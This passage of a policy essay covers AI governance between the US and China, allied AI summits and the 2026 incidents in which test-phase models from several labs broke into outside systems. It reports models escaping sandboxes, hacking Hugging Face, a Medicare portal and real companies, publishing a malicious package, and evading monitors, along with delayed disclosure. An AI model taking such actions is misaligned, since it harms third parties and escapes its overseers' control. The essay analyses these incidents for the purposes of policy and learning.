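Earlier research supports her starting point. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied military alliances between 1919 and 1989 in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They found that non-democracies became more likely to violate their alliances when a new leader relied on different groups of supporters from the last one, but democracies did not. American policy has since become less steady in some areas. The United States joined the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018. It joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

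Myrick has also tested how foreigners react to political polarisation in the United States. In *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022), she had some British adults read about it. They viewed the relationship between the two countries more negatively than people who had not, and the effect was stronger for their long-term expectations than for their immediate concerns. The experiment tested an ally's public. Chinese officials have watched American politics for too long to learn much from a short text, but they have seen the same reversals.

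This doubt differs from the distrust in Harari's argument. Beijing could believe that an American president sincerely wants to slow AI development and still expect the next one to speed it up. Either concern makes continued American cooperation seem less likely, but better personal relations between leaders would not ease doubts about the next president.

The United States has two main ways to make an international agreement. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party has held alone since the 1960s. A president can make many agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually drop them just as easily. Biden's executive order on AI, which was purely domestic, lasted less than 15 months. The incident channel can probably survive a change of president because it takes so little to maintain. An agreement to limit training for ten years would need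 support from both Democrats and Republicans.

Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) found that foreign threats did little to reduce partisan division, based on congressional speeches, opinion polls and a survey experiment about a threat from China. The parties tended to interpret a new threat in terms of their existing disagreements. This gives little reason to expect that a frightening technology would unite them.

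US policy on China has been steadier than its climate policy so far. Biden introduced the main controls on AI chips, and Trump has kept a version of them. But Democratic voters now favor cooperation with China much more than Republican voters do, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see Washington's shifting politics as a test of the current détente. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust with China first while the federal government moves slowly. California could exchange AI testing methods with Chinese regulators, but the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

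### Trust has not been enough among allies

The record of international AI summits doesn't show that allies coordinate on AI much more easily than rivals, although they should if distrust were the main obstacle.

| Summit statement | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
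| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, but America and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and told other governments to be wary of working with authoritarian ones. Britain objected that the statement lacked practical detail about global governance and contained too little about national security. Neither ally refused mainly because it distrusted France or the other signatories. Signing such a statement commits a country to very little, so the table mostly shows which governments liked the wording.

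The network of AI safety institutes is a better test because its members do technical work together. The institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on threats such as cyberattacks and crime. In June, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models, but the Commerce Department also told it to assess foreign adversaries' AI and guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

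The network's members have continued to work together on testing methods, even though European trust in the United States fell steeply over the same period. Cooperation between American and Russian nuclear scientists also survived a loss of trust for a time. The network's members have not agreed on common limits, but American policy would have prevented that no matter how much they trusted each other.

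The United States also stopped supporting the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It backed the first edition in January 2025 but, according to Time, declined to back the second in February 2026, though China and Britain backed it. American scientists still contributed as individuals. Supporting the report requires almost no trust, because it recommends no particular policy and does not require governments to reveal secrets. The administration's lack of interest in international work on AI risk is therefore a more likely explanation than distrust.

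Trust does seem to matter when governments share access to sensitive technology. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The United States and China have done nothing comparable. A Chinese official who proposed it would have to explain why American companies should show unreleased models to a government that the United States accuses of tolerating model theft.

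## Did the AI incidents of 2026 lead to learning or blame?

The AI incidents of 2026 led to both learning and blame, and so far the blame doesn't seem to have stopped the learning. When the American developer OpenAI admitted in July that its models had hacked another company, its competitor Anthropic began searching its records within two days. Australia's government was angry that it heard about a breach twelve weeks late, but it also examined how its own agencies had handled the news.

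Fear of blame may have delayed that warning by a few weeks, but most of the delay happened because OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done.

### What happened, and who knew

In each case, a developer was training or testing a model, usually without the public version's safeguards, and the model got into someone else's computer systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the victim learned of it |
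|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July | July, before OpenAI named its models |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one victim not yet reached) |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |

The Australian case is the best documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. An OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September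 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

Staff at Services Australia found OpenAI's email the next afternoon, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the agent accessed only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data.

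The intrusion into Hugging Face, the platform that hosts AI models, was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. The models used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a piece of OpenAI's internal software, to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the breach first, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source a few days later (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*).

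OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion describes earlier incidents in which agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in unexpected ways in May, then compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The pattern of warning signs is easier to see afterwards, but these events happened inside one company, where distrust between countries could not have kept anyone from learning about them.

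Anthropic's incidents all happened in hacking exercises that an outside testing company had built. The models' instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the worst data loss, in which Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

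Meta and Google later admitted to similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What the developers learned from each other

Anthropic's review is the clearest case of one organisation learning from another's failure. OpenAI published its admission on 21 July. Anthropic started searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three intrusions the next day. On 27 July it told the victims it could reach, and on 30 July it told the public. Anthropic didn't need to trust OpenAI to see that the same thing might have happened in its own tests.

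Anthropic also urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. The admissions by Meta and Google are consistent with each company checking after it saw another admit to problems, though the order of events alone doesn't prove this.

Some of the resulting changes are specific enough to copy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts. The company now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. It also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured machine does have access, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to think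 that the real internet is part of the exercise.

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face intrusion. It built simulations based partly on that account and tested several models in them. Anthropic had deliberately trained one of these models in environments that rewarded cheating, and that model tended to break out and attack simulated outside systems. This result supports Anthropic's view that flawed training makes such incidents more likely.

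But a company's first explanation of an incident may be too favorable to the company. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and listed several ways they differed from OpenAI's. Some of the differences were real, since OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw while Anthropic's had used access that was already open. Yet the account also resembled the ultimate attribution error, in which people blame their own side's failings on circumstances. In September, after closer study, Anthropic withdrew much of the account. It concluded that the models had ignored evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

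Anthropic discovered the January intrusion, which its July search had missed, while preparing for an outside review. It was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity. METR's agreement lets it interview Anthropic's employees and see confidential information for an initial eight weeks. Foreign experts had no such access to the Soviet inquiry into Chernobyl.

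The lessons have not fully fixed the problem. In a simulation of the incident with the booby-trapped package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of the new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

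It is hard to say how many of the incidents earlier openness would have prevented. If Anthropic had noticed the January intrusion at once and published an account, other companies might have checked their connections before the spring. That would have helped with Anthropic's later accidents, which had the same cause, but it probably would not have stopped OpenAI's models from exploiting a flaw nobody knew about.

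### Blame in Australia

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach from New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the delay utterly unacceptable but described the breach's impact as relatively minor. Neither treated the breach as an attack, and they directed their anger at OpenAI rather than the United States.

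OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. It also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers. Public criticism therefore produced more cooperation from OpenAI, at least in the short run.

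The government also examined its own response. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), has chapters on reporting duties and criminal law, but also on how agencies share information and decide when to alert ministers. Both were weaknesses, since OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Marles nevertheless said the review showed that Australia already had very good protections, and the government at first published only the recommendations.

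On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator with power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't "rapidly" report cyber incidents. Legislation is due in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that there is no new duty to report yet, and no start date. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

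The review's suggested penalty for late reporting would give companies a reason to report incidents quickly. The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This could make developers more careful, but it would also discourage openness, because a company's report could be used as evidence against it. Australia could reduce this problem by waiving penalties for honest accidents that developers report promptly, as American aviation does for pilots, while still prosecuting recklessness.

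### Investigations and lawsuits elsewhere

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Both companies had publicly disclosed their incidents, and other developers may conclude that full disclosure attracts investigators, which would fit the argument's third claim. But the Commission has to investigate serious cases if its rules are to have any effect, and the companies' disclosures may count in their favour.

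In November, Public Citizen and other American non-profit groups sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. This suit differs from one over a particular accident, but a company lawyer might conclude from either that the company should say less in public.

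So far there is little sign that blame is discouraging disclosure. Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident in September, after weeks of attention to the first three, and its account was more critical of its own models than the one in July. It is too early to know whether the investigations and lawsuits will make the next accounts shorter.

### Did fear delay the disclosures, or did penalties produce them?

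Developers may have disclosed the incidents late because they feared blame, in which case governments should punish them less. But fear of worse punishment if someone else found out may be the only reason they disclosed anything, and then governments should punish silence more.

Both can be true at once. Suppose that reporting an accident costs a company F in fines and bad publicity. If the company hides the accident, there is a chance d that someone finds out, and it then pays F plus an extra penalty L for the concealment. A company that cares only about these costs will report when

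F ≤ d(F + L),

which simplifies to L ≥ F(1 − d)/d. If there is an even chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment has to be at least as large as the cost of reporting. If the chance is only 10%, it has to be nine times as large. Governments can therefore encourage reporting by reducing the blame for honest accidents, by punishing concealment or by making concealment harder.

The chance of discovery was low in most of these cases. Services Australia didn't know about the breach until it read OpenAI's email, and the two victims that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed anything either. But Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. OpenAI identified its models within days in that case, but took at least 29 days to warn Australia after recording the Medicare breach. This difference fits the formula, but OpenAI may also have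 simply treated the more damaging intrusion as more urgent.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI also attributes the delay to wanting to finish its investigation so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was working through an enormous number of runs. But Anthropic told victims only three days after finding its first incidents, so a complete account can't have been necessary for a warning. Marles has also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't mention the breach when they met in early September, though Altman may not have known about it.

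Fear of blame can explain the 29 days at most, because up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI had recorded what happened. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Better monitoring would have shortened these delays more than any change in how governments assign blame, unless the companies avoided looking because they feared what they would find. The records don't show whether they did, though Anthropic looked as soon as it had a specific reason to.

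The evidence also doesn't show that only the threat of penalties produced the disclosures. Anthropic volunteered incidents that the victims had missed, and it isn't clear that any law required it to publish them. It may have hoped to compare well with OpenAI or to support its case for slowing AI development. A company can also reasonably fear that its staff will leak the information. None of these motives depends on a regulator, though a court or regulator could strengthen some of them.

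### What the reporting rules cover

California, New York and the European Union had passed laws on reporting AI incidents before the summer of 2026, but the laws were poorly suited to that year's incidents.

| Place | In force | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours |
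| European Union | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |

Developers can also sign a voluntary European code that sets firmer deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

If California's deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia. New York's deadline would have been 15 August. But California's list of reportable incidents mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if that makes a catastrophe much more likely. Access to some aggregated health statistics would probably not count. The EU law also sets a high threshold for serious incidents, and some lawyers argue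 that its research exemption covers tests of unreleased models.

Even a report that met these deadlines would have gone to officials in California, New York or the EU, and none of the three laws guarantees that they would have told the Australian government. Australia also had no right to take part in OpenAI's inquiry and had to rely on what the company chose to share. By contrast, a country whose aircraft crashes abroad can send a representative to the investigation under Annex 13.

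The gap matters more between rivals. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to its authorities within hours. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital, the Chinese authorities might therefore know long before the US government, and would have to decide whether to tell it. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September could carry such a warning, but no publicly known rule requires either of them to send one.

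### How much do these cases say about rivals?

Australia is an American ally and had several advantages that Washington or Beijing would lack. OpenAI wants Australian customers and has reason to care about the country as a site for data centres, so Australian lawmakers could expect its executive to answer their questions. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China, so an apology there would win it no customers.

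Australian ministers also had little reason to suspect that an American company had meant to steal health statistics. They would have found the same email harder to believe from a Chinese developer. In 2024 Australia's cyber agency publicly accused a Chinese state-backed group of repeatedly hacking Australian networks, and a rogue AI agent would be a convenient excuse for another break-in. Officials could reasonably have concluded that the incident was espionage. The Medicare case therefore doesn't show that a distrustful government would have been as calm.

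Some Chinese reactions to the incidents favoured cooperation. In September, Xiao cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to keep talking, though Xiao could just as easily have used it as an example of American recklessness. Xinhua's report on the Medicare breach, on 24 September, is a plain account of what Marles said, including his assurance that the impact was minor. But one news item is weak evidence of how Chinese officials or state media treated the incidents in general.

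Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, in its response to the intrusion, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The model is open, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and Hugging Face didn't have to trust the developer with the evidence. Hugging Face then published a technical account that Chinese developers could read as easily as American ones.

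This kind of learning needs very little trust, because a developer can test a published lesson on its own systems. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American, so their conduct can't show whether a Chinese developer would publish an equally embarrassing report, or whether Americans would believe it. These companies might also have been less open if their models had broken into a Chinese ministry, because they would have had to consider American secrecy rules and possible retaliation, neither of which mattered much in Canberra.
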